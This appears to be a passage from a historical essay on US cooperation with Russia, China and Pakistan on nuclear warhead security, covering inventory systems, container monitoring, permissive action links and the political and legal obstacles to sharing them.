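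Direct talks with the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Russian defence ministry that looks after warheads, began after new agreements in April 1995. The Pentagon bought 50 kilometres of triple-layered fencing with sensors. The directorate insisted on shipping and installing it without American help, because it did not want Americans to learn about its sites.

The talks then turned to keeping track of the warheads. Each one had a paper "passport" that recorded everything anyone did to it, and storage sites sent their data to headquarters by fax over secure lines. The directorate estimated that a full count would take two to three weeks. In 1995 the American team built a demonstration in Moscow with a dummy database of unclassified historical data and computers standing in for a control centre and distant storage sites. The Russians were interested but worried that the software, made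 by the American company Oracle, might contain a back door through which the West could track Russian warheads, and that someone outside might pick up the computers' stray signals.

After weeks of negotiation, Oracle let Russian software experts examine its code at its headquarters in California. They worked in a clean room and could not bring in electronics or even pen and paper. The Pentagon also paid for shielding in the walls of the server rooms, which helped protect Russian secrets from spies, including American ones. American export law ruled out sharing classified shielding standards, so the Russians got the best commercial material instead. The Russian defence ministry then checked everything itself, reviewing the software and x-raying the hardware.

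The system grew in three phases to 42 sites and cost the United States about $115 million. The Russians said it could count the whole inventory within a couple of hours. They supplied the encryption and loaded the data, and they never had to reveal serial numbers, passcodes or dismantlement schedules. Americans could not enter the main control centre in Moscow once it was finished.

The last phase added eleven sites at Strategic Rocket Forces bases, which also held deployed missiles. This revived the 1962 argument about whether better control makes a rival's forces more usable. The Pentagon did not want to help Russia manage weapons that were ready to fire, so it required extensive analysis before it would approve the sites. The Russian ministry gave assurances that the warheads in these bunkers were in storage under the 12th Main Directorate. The Americans could judge these assurances by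 their years of contact with the directorate, but they could not inspect the database.

### From a joint test to a formal exchange

The laboratories' cooperation began with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Soviet and American scientists measured the power of a nuclear test at each other's test sites. Evgeny Avrorin, a leading scientist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, says in Doomed to Cooperate's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2016) that the trust this created shaped all the later work.

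He also remembers that the Soviet side feared the measuring cables would pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something secret about the device. At first, the Soviets could hardly explain this fear without giving away the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need, so that each side could get only the number it wanted.

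In December 1992 Russian specialists visited Los Alamos to discuss a storage building for nuclear material. During the visit they asked for a private meeting about dismantling warheads. Rady Ilkaev, of the weapons laboratory in Sarov, named some areas where consultation might help and warned that both sides would have to manage it carefully. Paul White of Los Alamos thought this was an unprecedented opportunity and asked Washington for guidance.

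The laboratories went ahead on their own while they waited for an answer. Sandia set aside $1 million from its weapons budget, and the State Department agreed to joint seminars. In July 1993 six Americans travelled to Ekaterinburg, where about thirty Russians greeted them with a shout of "Colleagues!" By the end of September the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total. At symposia over the following months, specialists discussed accident-resistant containers, hazardous materials and explosives. The Russian security services saw that scientists could talk to foreigners without breaking the rules, which Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk considers one of the symposia's main benefits.

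The governments then moved fairly quickly. Russian officials presented a draft agreement in October 1993, and negotiations began in February 1994. The two energy ministers signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange on 16 December 1994, two months after Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act. The exchange took effect in June 1995.

The Russians had several reasons to take part. Ilkaev says the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had convinced Russian weapons scientists that safety needed technical solutions as well as rules, and that the Americans were ahead in these. Olga Vorontsova, also of Sarov, mentions terrorism by insiders, a danger that nobody in the Soviet Union had thought possible. Money mattered as well. Yuri Barmakov directed VNIIA, the Moscow institute that designs the non-nuclear parts of Russian warheads, much as Sandia does for American ones. He admits that the first motives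 were curiosity and material interest, since even modest contracts were a great help. Voznyuk denies that economics was the main reason. Both may be right about their own institutes.

The exchange had three working groups. One dealt with dismantling warheads, another with protecting them externally through better storage, transport and monitoring, and the third with emergencies and the handling of sensitive information. Engineers worked on controlling access to stores, tags and seals that show tampering, and sensors for containers. They also discussed the risks from lightning and insiders. None of the projects the participants describe was for a coded lock inside a warhead.

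The most sensitive meeting, held in Sarov in June 2000, was the first formal discussion of the dismantling problems that the Russians had raised more than seven years earlier. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* reports that a Russian engineer told the audience, "Nuclear weapons stink when taken apart." Specialists from Livermore explained how they used a solvent to remove explosive that had stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russians said at once that the Americans had given them a gift.

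### TOBOS

The best example of how the exchange worked is a system for monitoring warheads in their containers. It began as AMIS, the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System. When engineers moved it to Russian military test sites, the project became TOBOS, a Russian abbreviation for "technologies for the safety of dangerous systems."

VNIIA tested AMIS in a building in southern Moscow that opened for this purpose in December 1999. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, a paper by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes the procedure. A truck brings a container into the building and a crane unloads it. In the next room, staff inspect it, confirm what it holds, attach a monitoring device and enter it in the inventory. They then lock it in a vault, where the device regularly reports the container's condition to a control room in the building and to another about 15 kilometres away.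 If someone opened or moved the container, the guards should know almost immediately. The device could not stop an intruder, but an early alarm would help guards respond while a lock was still delaying the intruder.

Sandia was developing a similar system of its own, called T-1, but the Russian military doubted that it could trust any Western technology with its most sensitive assets. It had accepted Oracle's software only after its own experts had read the code. A container monitor posed a greater risk. Every container would have carried one, sending out messages from beside a warhead, and a hidden function could presumably have revealed the warhead's location to a foreign government.

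The Russian institutes designed AMIS themselves, with Russian commercial companies. Sandia gave VNIIA a T-1 to test, and VNIIA gave Sandia an AMIS. According to Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA, the tests showed that both systems worked and did much the same things. Each side could share a finished device because a monitor on the outside of a container reveals very little about the warhead inside. This differed from negative guidance, which had let American scientists comment on French designs without showing their own.

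The building helped both sides keep their secrets. VNIIA designed it to reproduce the operations of a Russian military store in unclassified form, so the Americans could see how the equipment performed without visiting a real one. The engineers wrote of "hazardous cargo" and used simulated operations. Russian officers could easily visit, watch the equipment at work and point out what soldiers would find too awkward to use. These visits probably did as much as the technology to get the system accepted.

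In TOBOS, the 12th Main Directorate tested versions of AMIS for storage, trucks and trains at a defence ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg. Sviridov believes TOBOS was the only project under the exchange that actively involved both countries' military agencies as well as their laboratories. He says the Russian military later installed some of the technologies at its own facilities. Sviridov is an engineer who helped to build the system, and no independent count of the installations is public.

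### Resistance and the end of the exchange

The laboratories met resistance in Washington from the beginning. David Nokes, who ran Sandia's early programme, recalls that every decision had to pass through several agencies, and that many officials still saw Russia as the enemy. In the first years the work was "nobody's day job". The Russians left a ministers' meeting with the impression that they would receive fast American computers, but the State and Commerce Departments forbade the sale, and the Russians resented this for years.

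Some Russian agencies balked at the agreement. When the veteran weapons designer Arkady Brish lectured in America, his minister told him to explain general approaches and avoid details. Roger Hagengruber of Sandia blames the Americans for part of the later Russian suspicion. He says that companies and former officials tried to profit from the work, and that many people broke their promises to the Russians. He believes this and what he calls "nuclear tourism" led the Russian security service to take a harder line.

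The governments renewed the exchange in 2000 and extended it to the dismantling of warheads, in wording that White calls deliberately ambiguous. The exchange gained more money, other American laboratories and new aims such as transparency, which meant letting one country confirm that the other was taking warheads apart. Inspectors needed specific details for this, whereas safety engineers could talk in general terms. Russian authorities rejected joint computer modelling of dismantlement, and in 2003 they told their laboratories to sign no new contracts. The agreement expired in 2005. By 2006 there were no new projects, and Sandia had wound up the remaining work by 2009.

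Many Americans think Russia ended the exchange because it was tightening security, while some Russians blame American demands about liability (who would pay if something went wrong). Liability was already slowing contracts by 2003, but the formal American documents on liability and intellectual property came in 2006, after the agreement had lapsed, so they can better explain why nobody revived it than why it failed. The Sandia participants mostly blame the loss of focus, and Vorontsova, on the Russian side, makes the same complaint. This is the most convincing explanation because people on both sides give it. Vorontsova also thinks the programme had largely achieved its purpose. Russia also had more money by then, so the contracts mattered less.

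The participants give friendship much of the credit for their results, and *The Human Dimension* (Kassianova and Hecker, 2016) calls personal trust integral to the effort. But the agreement ended even though the friendships continued. The Pentagon's track had a narrower purpose and a military customer that wanted the equipment, and it lasted until its own agreement expired in 2013.

Little is publicly known about any contacts between the weapons laboratories in 2025 and 2026. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* recommends reviving such cooperation to avoid a three-way arms race with Russia and China. The former Pentagon team member suggests starting again with warhead inventories, since each side already knows how the other's system works and both have reason to fear hackers.

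## China's unanswered request for locks, 1990–1999

Chinese weapons scientists asked Americans for help with permissive action links (PALs) at least once and perhaps twice, but the United States never gave it. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on guarding and counting nuclear material, but China ended that work in 1999 after a congressional committee accused it of using its contacts with the American laboratories to collect secrets.

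### Who asked, and when

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China about 40 times. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) traces the request to Harold Agnew, the physicist who had suggested locks after touring NATO's bases in 1960. By 1982 Agnew had left Los Alamos and was running a private company, General Atomics. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to the Chinese weapons programme, arranged for him to see the Lop Nur nuclear test site, where no Westerner had been before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked a lot about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. He carried their request for PAL technology back to Washington, where Energy Department officials turned it down, telling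 him the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, dates China's interest in PALs to the years after 1989, when the army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. Hecker, who was running Los Alamos in those years and met the leaders of the Chinese programme, says they made overtures about the safety and security of nuclear weapons in general, but he mentions no separate request for PALs.

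The best evidence on this point is a white paper that Hecker and his colleagues wrote for the Energy Department in May 1994. It records the general overtures but, as Hecker describes it, links the interest in PALs to Agnew's visit. Los Alamos therefore probably knew of no newer formal request at that time. A Chinese scientist could still have asked another American visitor informally, or talked about weapon security in a way that the visitor took to include locks. Hecker also says that the request was answered with a refusal.

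The reason officials gave Agnew was weak, because the treaty counts China as a nuclear-weapon state and, on a plain reading, allows other countries to help such a state with locks. The Atomic Energy Act was a much more serious obstacle, because no rival could meet its conditions for receiving secret weapon data. Agnew told this story in an interview long afterwards, and he may have remembered only part of what the officials said.

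### Doubts about control of the arsenal

China had its own reasons to worry about who controlled its weapons. In 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, the military commander in Xinjiang reportedly threatened to seize the Lop Nur base if radicals from Beijing moved against him. In October 1969 Lin Biao, the defence minister, put the armed forces on alert against a Soviet attack, apparently before Mao Zedong had approved the order. In the spring of 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters.

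When an army splits, the officers guarding a warhead may not know whose orders are valid, or may side with one faction, and a lock could stop them from firing it. A lock would not have made Xu obey, since he declined an order to use force. Hecker writes that the turmoil of the late 1980s underlined the risks to the security of Chinese weapons and material.

The warheads had little built-in protection. According to the 1994 white paper, Chinese designers had concentrated on reliability, and the army kept the weapons safe through strict handling rules. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, so an explosion starting at a single point in the conventional explosive could have produced a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack explosives that resist shock and fire. Chinese scientists who wanted to improve this had several things to learn from the Americans, including locks.

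Work on safety was also hard to separate from work on better weapons. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements before a test ban took effect. China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur the week of his visit without telling him. Research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, indicates that this test was for a new generation of warheads that would later allow one missile to carry several. China claimed its first success with the safer explosives only in July 1996.

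### How the laboratories made contact

In June 1990, a year after the Tiananmen killings, Yang brought five Americans to Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Hecker says the Chinese knew that only two of them were weapons scientists. The other three, including Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, worked in intelligence analysis. Ding counts nine American trips to China between 1990 and 1999, while Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* reports that Stillman alone received at least ten invitations between 1990 and 2001. The counts cover different years, and Ding's may describe a single series of visits.

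The Chinese let these visitors see a great deal. They may have wanted the visitors to report that China's weapons worked, but they also hoped to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research. Hecker thinks this interested the Chinese more than the details of any one weapon.

In February 1994 Yang led five people from the Chinese programme to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They included General Qian Shaojun, a senior official of the military body that oversaw the programme, and Hu Side, who would soon head the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. The visitors also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, since Americans had been to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

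Hecker went to China in March. In May Yang advised him that a scientist could work directly with CAEP, but an official had to go through the military authorities in Beijing, and that there should be "no mixing". Hecker took his white paper to Washington in June, and in late July the State Department approved scientific contacts between the laboratories.

In October Hecker and four colleagues spent a week at CAEP's main site in Mianyang and at institutes in Beijing. Their hosts gave them a written list of eight possible subjects for joint work, ranging from lasers and shock waves to safeguards for nuclear material. The list did not include weapon safety, but Hecker recommended that subject to Washington as one of four to start with, because his hosts had shown particular interest in it in conversation. They may have preferred not to put such a sensitive request on paper.

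### What the programme shared

Hecker and the Energy Department's under secretary, Charles Curtis, had imagined cooperation like that with Russia, in which scientists chose most of the early projects. The State Department instead confined the first work with China to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, which are measures to detect diversion of nuclear material. A group of officials from six parts of the government supervised every contact. Hecker appealed to friendly officials for more freedom, but most officials in Washington were worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

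Steering groups from the two sides began meeting in 1995, followed by workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The programme held five major workshops in its first two years. Much of the work concerned physically protecting nuclear material and accounting for it, which means measuring and recording it precisely enough to notice when some is missing. The Americans also explained personnel reliability, their system for vetting staff. Other workshops covered export controls, treaty verification, and remote monitoring.

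The largest joint activity took place over a week in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. American and Chinese specialists showed officials and managers from the nuclear industry how devices for guarding and measuring material could work as one system. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) calls it the first substantive joint project.

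The institute was civilian, and its president had told Hecker that it did no defence work. Methods shown there could later reach the weapons complex through Chinese colleagues, and Hecker believes that many did. But the Americans lost the close ties they had built with weapon designers. Hu Side later told Hecker that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on guarding and accounting for material, so the programme had little to offer most of the people who might have designed or installed a lock.

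No American is known to have given China a PAL, a design for one, or advice on fitting one to a Chinese warhead. Los Alamos hoped to cooperate with China on weapon safety once joint work in less sensitive sciences had built enough trust.

### Why the locks stayed out

American officials feared that discussing locks would reveal how American weapons were designed. This was a reasonable fear for an advanced PAL, which sits deep inside the warhead. The fear grew in the mid-1990s. In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, the warhead of an American submarine missile. The national security adviser learned of this in April 1996, as the workshops were starting.

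However, concern about designs does not explain why the Americans could not discuss the general idea. McNaughton had described the lock publicly in 1962, and Chinese engineers could read his speech. But they could not get negative guidance of the kind France had sought from published sources, because it required Americans to comment on China's own arrangements.

The law also became less of a barrier when Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act in October 1994, the month Hecker visited Mianyang. The United States signed an agreement with Russia two months later but apparently never negotiated one with China.

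Politics explains this better. After Tiananmen, an administration that helped the Chinese army with its nuclear weapons could expect trouble in Congress, even if the help made those weapons harder to misuse. Helping China guard uranium against thieves was much easier to defend. The government was still willing to let weapons scientists meet, but the political risk influenced the choice of subjects. In 1994 the State Department chose the politically safest ones before the laboratories had tested how far they could go on weapon security.

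The Americans also expected to gain less technical knowledge from China than from Russia. China had conducted about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. Hecker acknowledges that the laboratories had worked with the Russians as peers and that China would have more to learn. In return, the Americans got a rare view of a secretive weapons programme, but officials who thought China was already stealing secrets were unlikely to think this fair.

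Chinese scientists had to worry about exposing weaknesses. To get useful advice, they would have had to say which warheads lacked locks, where the codes would be kept and how orders reached the troops. An enemy could use these facts to plan an attack that left the force unable to respond. The danger was greater for China, which had a few hundred weapons, than for the Soviet Union. The fear cannot have been overwhelming, since the same people let American intelligence specialists walk around their weapons sites. But an outsider can see a laboratory without learning how the army controls a warhead, and the Chinese may have been unwilling to reveal those controls.

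The two sides also lacked a common technical language. Ding reports that PALs were confused with another system, and that a glossary of terms was still under review in 1998. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a translator has to know whether the speaker is worried about accidents or theft. An American could offer to discuss "weapon safety" while his Chinese host heard an offer to discuss locks, and each could leave with a different idea of what the other had agreed to.

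This problem would have slowed any serious work on locks, because an engineer who misunderstands a term may install a part wrongly, but it is less convincing as a reason for the refusal. American officials had rejected Agnew's request years before anyone was compiling the glossary. People also normally fix such misunderstandings by continuing to talk, and the decision to keep weapon security off the agenda left little chance of that.

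### How the Cox Report closed the channel

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October the committee extended its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories. It finished a classified report in January 1999, and the *New York Times* published a long story about Chinese spying at Los Alamos on 6 March. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the public report came out on 25 May, and its main charge was that China had stolen secret information on the W88 and six other American warheads.

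In its report, the committee also criticized the contacts themselves. The text reproduced by the Arms Control Association lists "extensive interactions" with American laboratory scientists among the ways China collected weapons information over 20 years. According to the USC U.S.-China Institute, the committee also alleged that CAEP had sought a very close relationship with the laboratories and sent both scientists and senior managers to them. After that, any American who proposed a private discussion of locks would have been proposing the kind of contact the committee had just condemned.

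Other reviewers disputed much of this. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah told the Director of Central Intelligence in April 1999 that China had obtained secret information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because these might benefit safety and command and control. Scholars at Stanford found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the Cox Report. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the press coverage, pleaded guilty to mishandling secret data and was never charged with espionage.

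American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, but the Chinese government formally ended it. The Chinese public and the scientists' families had heard that the country's nuclear pioneers owed their success to theft. Hu Side told Hecker that the report had hurt him and General Qian personally.

This resentment outlasted the scandal. In January 2004 Hu said he favoured resuming cooperation, but Qian wanted a senior American official to state in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, also favoured resumption, but he could get his colleagues to accept only "legal", not "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration signed such a statement, and the weapons laboratories' programme did not resume.

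Hecker considers the Cox Report's effect a serious loss, though as a founder of the programme he has a stake in that judgment. The report probably did not prevent an imminent transfer of PALs, because after five years the programme had only reached a demonstration at a civilian institute, and work on weapon security was still a hope for later. But the report led to the loss of the people and routine meetings that might have shown whether the programme could extend to weapon security.

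### Locks on Chinese weapons now

China has published no detailed account of how it prevents unauthorised use of its warheads. Foreign experts disagree about whether the warheads have coded locks, and no published evidence settles the question. Some think China still relies mainly on central storage, strict custody and keeping warheads separate from missiles. Others think its engineers have developed something equivalent to a PAL, which would be well within their abilities today.

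The 1994 white paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Hecker has since reviewed Russian publications and found signs that the two countries' weapons institutes cooperated from 1992 onwards. In May 1993, a Russian team went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind used in weapons research. A June 2020 letter from CAEP's president confirms that the relationship was continuing. But the subjects Hecker found were mostly scientific, with little on safety or security. He cites no document about locks, so the suggestion that Russia helped with them remains a guess.

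Whether China's warheads have locks matters more now than it did in the 1990s. A small force can manage without locks while its warheads are stored apart from its missiles. Hecker writes that China may now have about 600 warheads and is moving towards a larger and more varied missile force at higher readiness. The American government expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. As China keeps more of them on ready missiles or on submarines at sea, separate storage protects fewer of them, and China needs either locks or great confidence in its crews.

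### Contacts since the break

Civilian cooperation recovered within a few years. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities and removed thousands of radiation sources from other places. The two governments also built a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing. It opened in March 2016 and trains people to protect nuclear material. CAEP mostly did not take part, because nobody had met Qian's conditions.

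Hecker moved in 2005 to Stanford University, where he could meet CAEP's people without using the forbidden phrase "lab-to-lab". From 2014 to 2019, Stanford and CAEP's Center for Strategic Studies held six workshops in Beijing, funded mainly by two American foundations. The early ones covered smuggled nuclear material, dirty bombs that scatter radioactivity, and nuclear forensics, which traces material to its origin. In August 2016, young specialists from both countries invented ways terrorists might attack an imaginary city with radioactive material. The next year, another group tested how well different arrangements of detectors would catch such attackers. The last two workshops were about North Korea.

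Brandt and Hecker explain that they avoided the technical design of security systems, partly because Americans were worried about losing intellectual property. They also thought China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted, so discussing the threats was more useful. None of the six workshops was about locks on Chinese or American weapons. The pandemic stopped the series in early 2020.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, now runs one of the few remaining channels. On 28 and 29 July 2026, it met Chinese experts at the Center of Excellence, together with a Chinese arms control association and the state agency that operates the building (NTI, 2026). The group has met several times since 2018 to discuss new risks to nuclear security. Its members do not negotiate for their governments, and NTI says the governments' own engagement on the subject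 has broken down. Hecker describes the two countries' military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent".

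## Security aid to Pakistan without locks, 1998–2007

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government, the fourth time the army had taken power. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that al-Qaeda, then based in neighbouring Afghanistan, might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. Over the next six years the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but it did not supply permissive action links (PALs) or environmental sensing devices (ESDs).

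### A new arsenal under a military government

Pakistan's generals set up a command system soon after the tests. The Strategic Plans Division, the military body that runs the nuclear programme, began work in early 1999. In February 2000 Musharraf announced the National Command Authority, in which senior ministers and the service chiefs decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who once directed the division's arms control work, describes both bodies in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019). He writes that Pakistani policymakers thought a new nuclear power had a greater duty to explain its command system than to declare a doctrine.

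The United States was at first reluctant to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. Shortly after the coup, the Carnegie Endowment (1999), a research institute, observed that American officials had withheld safety technology from new nuclear states because they feared that sharing it would undermine the credibility of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It warned that this policy might increase the danger in the few countries that already had the weapons. Its claim that only close European allies had received such help was too strong, because American and Russian laboratories were then working together on warhead safety. By July 2000, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons and Ballistic Missile Proliferation in India and Pakistan* (2000) listed technical help for safer arsenals as one of four broad approaches open to the United States.

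The attacks of 2001 made the idea urgent. The Congressional Research Service (2007) later described the main challenges as keeping Pakistan's command structure intact, protecting its weapons physically, and stopping insiders from spreading nuclear technology. A. Q. Khan, who ran one of Pakistan's nuclear laboratories, had already passed materials and expertise to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A lock that could keep a thief or a rebellious officer from firing a warhead could not stop a scientist from selling what he knew.

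Pakistani officials wanted to learn how the Americans protected and controlled their nuclear weapons, including with PALs and ESDs as well as fences and guards. But according to Feroz Khan, they wanted only the general concept of the locks, presumably so that their own engineers could work out the details.

### What the money bought

The *New York Times* revealed the full programme on 18 November 2007, having known about it since 2004. It had held the story at the White House's request, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NY Times Says It Held Back Story on Pakistan-US Nuclear Security Program*. The *Washington Post* had reported part of the programme a week before the *Times*. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* quotes the *Post* on "tens of millions of dollars worth of equipment", including intrusion detectors and identification systems.

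The *Times* described a larger effort. As Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, summarised it, the United States had trained Pakistani staff on American soil and sent equipment including helicopters, night-vision devices, fencing and nuclear detectors. A training centre in Pakistan was due to open that year but was still far from ready. The administration had kept the spending in secret parts of the federal budget, according to Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*.

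The programme was small compared with other American spending. The policy paper *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* puts it at about one per cent of all American assistance to Pakistan over the same period, which implies total assistance of roughly $10 billion. The warhead inventory system in Russia alone had cost the Pentagon more than the Pakistan programme.

According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), a spokesperson for Pakistan's Foreign Office responded the next day that the story was a distorted and exaggerated picture of Pakistan's efforts to learn from other countries' best practices. The spokesperson added that Pakistan's "red lines" on cooperation had always been clear. The statement did not deny the cooperation. Pakistan could easily accept fences, detectors and training within those limits, because it could use them without telling anyone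 how its warheads worked.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* lists suggestions for American help ranging from "guards and gates" to use-control locks (PALs). Many nuclear specialists in the American government favoured sharing PALs because they thought no arsenal was more exposed to terrorists than Pakistan's. Some accounts say that Washington offered the locks, but the administration decided that it could not legally supply them, so the offer was more likely an exploratory discussion than a firm proposal.

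### Whether a lock was forbidden help

Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is a non-nuclear-weapon state under its terms. Article I therefore forbids the United States to help Pakistan make nuclear weapons, acquire them, or gain control over them. American lawyers disagreed about whether supplying a lock for a Pakistani warhead would count as such help.

On the strict reading, supplying a PAL or explaining how to fit one counts as helping to make a nuclear weapon, because the PAL is part of the warhead. Pakistan was still producing warheads, and American locks could have gone into new ones. A lawyer could also cite the words "control over such weapons", because a lock gives a government firmer control over weapons held by its soldiers. This second argument seems weaker, since the government already controlled the weapons and would not have acquired them from anyone.

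On the permissive reading, the treaty forbids help in getting a bomb, and Pakistan already had one. Its warheads could explode without locks, so withholding locks would not have reduced its arsenal, while supplying them would have served the treaty's purpose by making nuclear use less likely. But help with a lock can become help with the weapon. An American advising on the arming circuit might notice a fault that would make the warhead fail, and would then have to either keep quiet or improve a Pakistani bomb. ESDs make this problem worse, because their designers have to discuss how the missile flies and when the warhead should arm.

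The permissive reading is convincing for a general explanation of how locks work, and probably for a lock on a storage container or a launcher, but the strict reading is more convincing for parts inside the warhead. The treaty sets up no body to settle such disputes, and the administration took the cautious view.

American law was also an obstacle. To share weapon data under the Atomic Energy Act's main route, the government would have had to show that the data would help Pakistan make atomic weapons, which would have come close to admitting a breach of Article I. The 1994 amendment might have offered a better route, but it requires a formal agreement, which would have treated Pakistan as an established nuclear power.

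### What Washington feared

Many American officials did not want to appear to reward a state for building the bomb. If Pakistan received advanced warhead technology a few years after its tests, other governments might conclude that Washington would eventually help any state that built one. The $100 million programme carried some of the same risk, which its secrecy partly contained. But guards and fences also protect civilian nuclear material, so officials could defend that aid more easily than warhead technology once the programme became public.

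Some officials also feared that a PAL would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. As in China's case, this was a sound objection to sharing an advanced PAL, but not to explaining the simple early ones. A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology abroad gave Washington another reason for caution, since a design given to Pakistan might have reached other countries.

Harold Agnew, who had carried China's request for locks to Washington, thought such worries missed the point. He said the most important thing, whether in India, Pakistan, China or Iran, was that the people handling the weapons could not use them without authorization.

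### What Islamabad feared

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a kill switch, a hidden function that would let the United States disable the weapons after delivery. A lock secretly designed to reject the correct code would leave Pakistan with a warhead it could not fire. The more advanced American PALs already accept a code that disables the weapon, so a Pakistani engineer could reasonably ask whether the United States had kept such a code for itself.

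The Americans would have found this hard to disprove. A remote signal might not reach a sealed warhead in a bunker, but a hidden fault could take effect without one when someone entered the code in wartime. Pakistan could have asked to inspect a PAL, as Russian experts had inspected Oracle's software, but the inspectors would have learned what Washington wanted to hide. Chinese officials have since raised a similar suspicion about American AI chips.

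Islamabad also feared that the Americans were looking for the weapons. An engineer who came to fit a lock would learn where at least one warhead was, and a foreign part might carry a tracking device. According to an account reproduced in *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons* (2017), Pakistan ordered its arsenal moved to at least six secret new locations after September 2001. The fear had some basis. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that the Pentagon drew up plans to remove the weapons if Pakistan lost control of them. A government that expects another country to seize its weapons in an emergency will not tell that country where they are or how to disable them.

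### Design first, or concept only

Feroz Khan describes how these fears produced a deadlock. American officials wanted to know the designs of Pakistan's weapons so that they could fit locks to them, but Pakistan would not reveal its designs and wanted only the general concept of the locks.

Both positions made technical sense. Without the warhead's design, the Americans could not have known where to put the lock, and a badly placed lock might be easy to bypass or might stop the weapon from working. But Pakistan relied on its weapons for defence against India, a much larger neighbour, and a foreign government that knew the designs could also work out the weapons' weaknesses.

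Negative guidance, the method France had asked for, would not have resolved this, because Pakistan would have had to describe its own designs. Pakistan also lacked France's status as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

American engineers could still have given a general briefing on the principles of coded locks without seeing a Pakistani design or showing an American one. The benefit would have been modest, because much of this information was already public. Pakistani engineers would have gained most from asking questions, but their questions would have revealed something about their weapons.

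### Whether locks would have made the force more dangerous

In peacetime, Pakistan relied on storing the parts of its warheads separately. Kristensen and colleagues record that Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of the complex that builds Pakistan's missiles, said in 2013 that a warhead was kept in three or four parts at three or four locations and "assembled only at the eleventh hour". A thief would have to raid several sites, and a rebellious officer at one of them would have only part of a weapon.

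Pakistan kept its weapons in pieces, and critics of sharing feared that locks would weaken this safeguard. As in the Soviet case, they thought that generals who trusted a code might keep their weapons ready to fire. The objection was stronger for Pakistan because, if its generals kept assembled weapons near the Indian border, thieves could steal a complete weapon and India would get less warning of an attack.

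Supporters replied that Pakistan would assemble the weapons in a crisis anyway. Khan sets out the choices its leaders would face:

- Disperse complete weapons, mounted on their missiles, and give commanders instructions for what to do if communications fail.
- Disperse the components separately and assemble them in the field when the order comes.
- Leave everything in peacetime storage.

He considers the last option the most stable, but thinks it would weaken deterrence. The second option protects best against accidents and misuse, but the weapons might not be ready after a surprise attack, and he thinks Pakistan would be highly unlikely to rely on it. The remaining option is to move complete weapons around during a war, when an unlocked warhead would be most dangerous.

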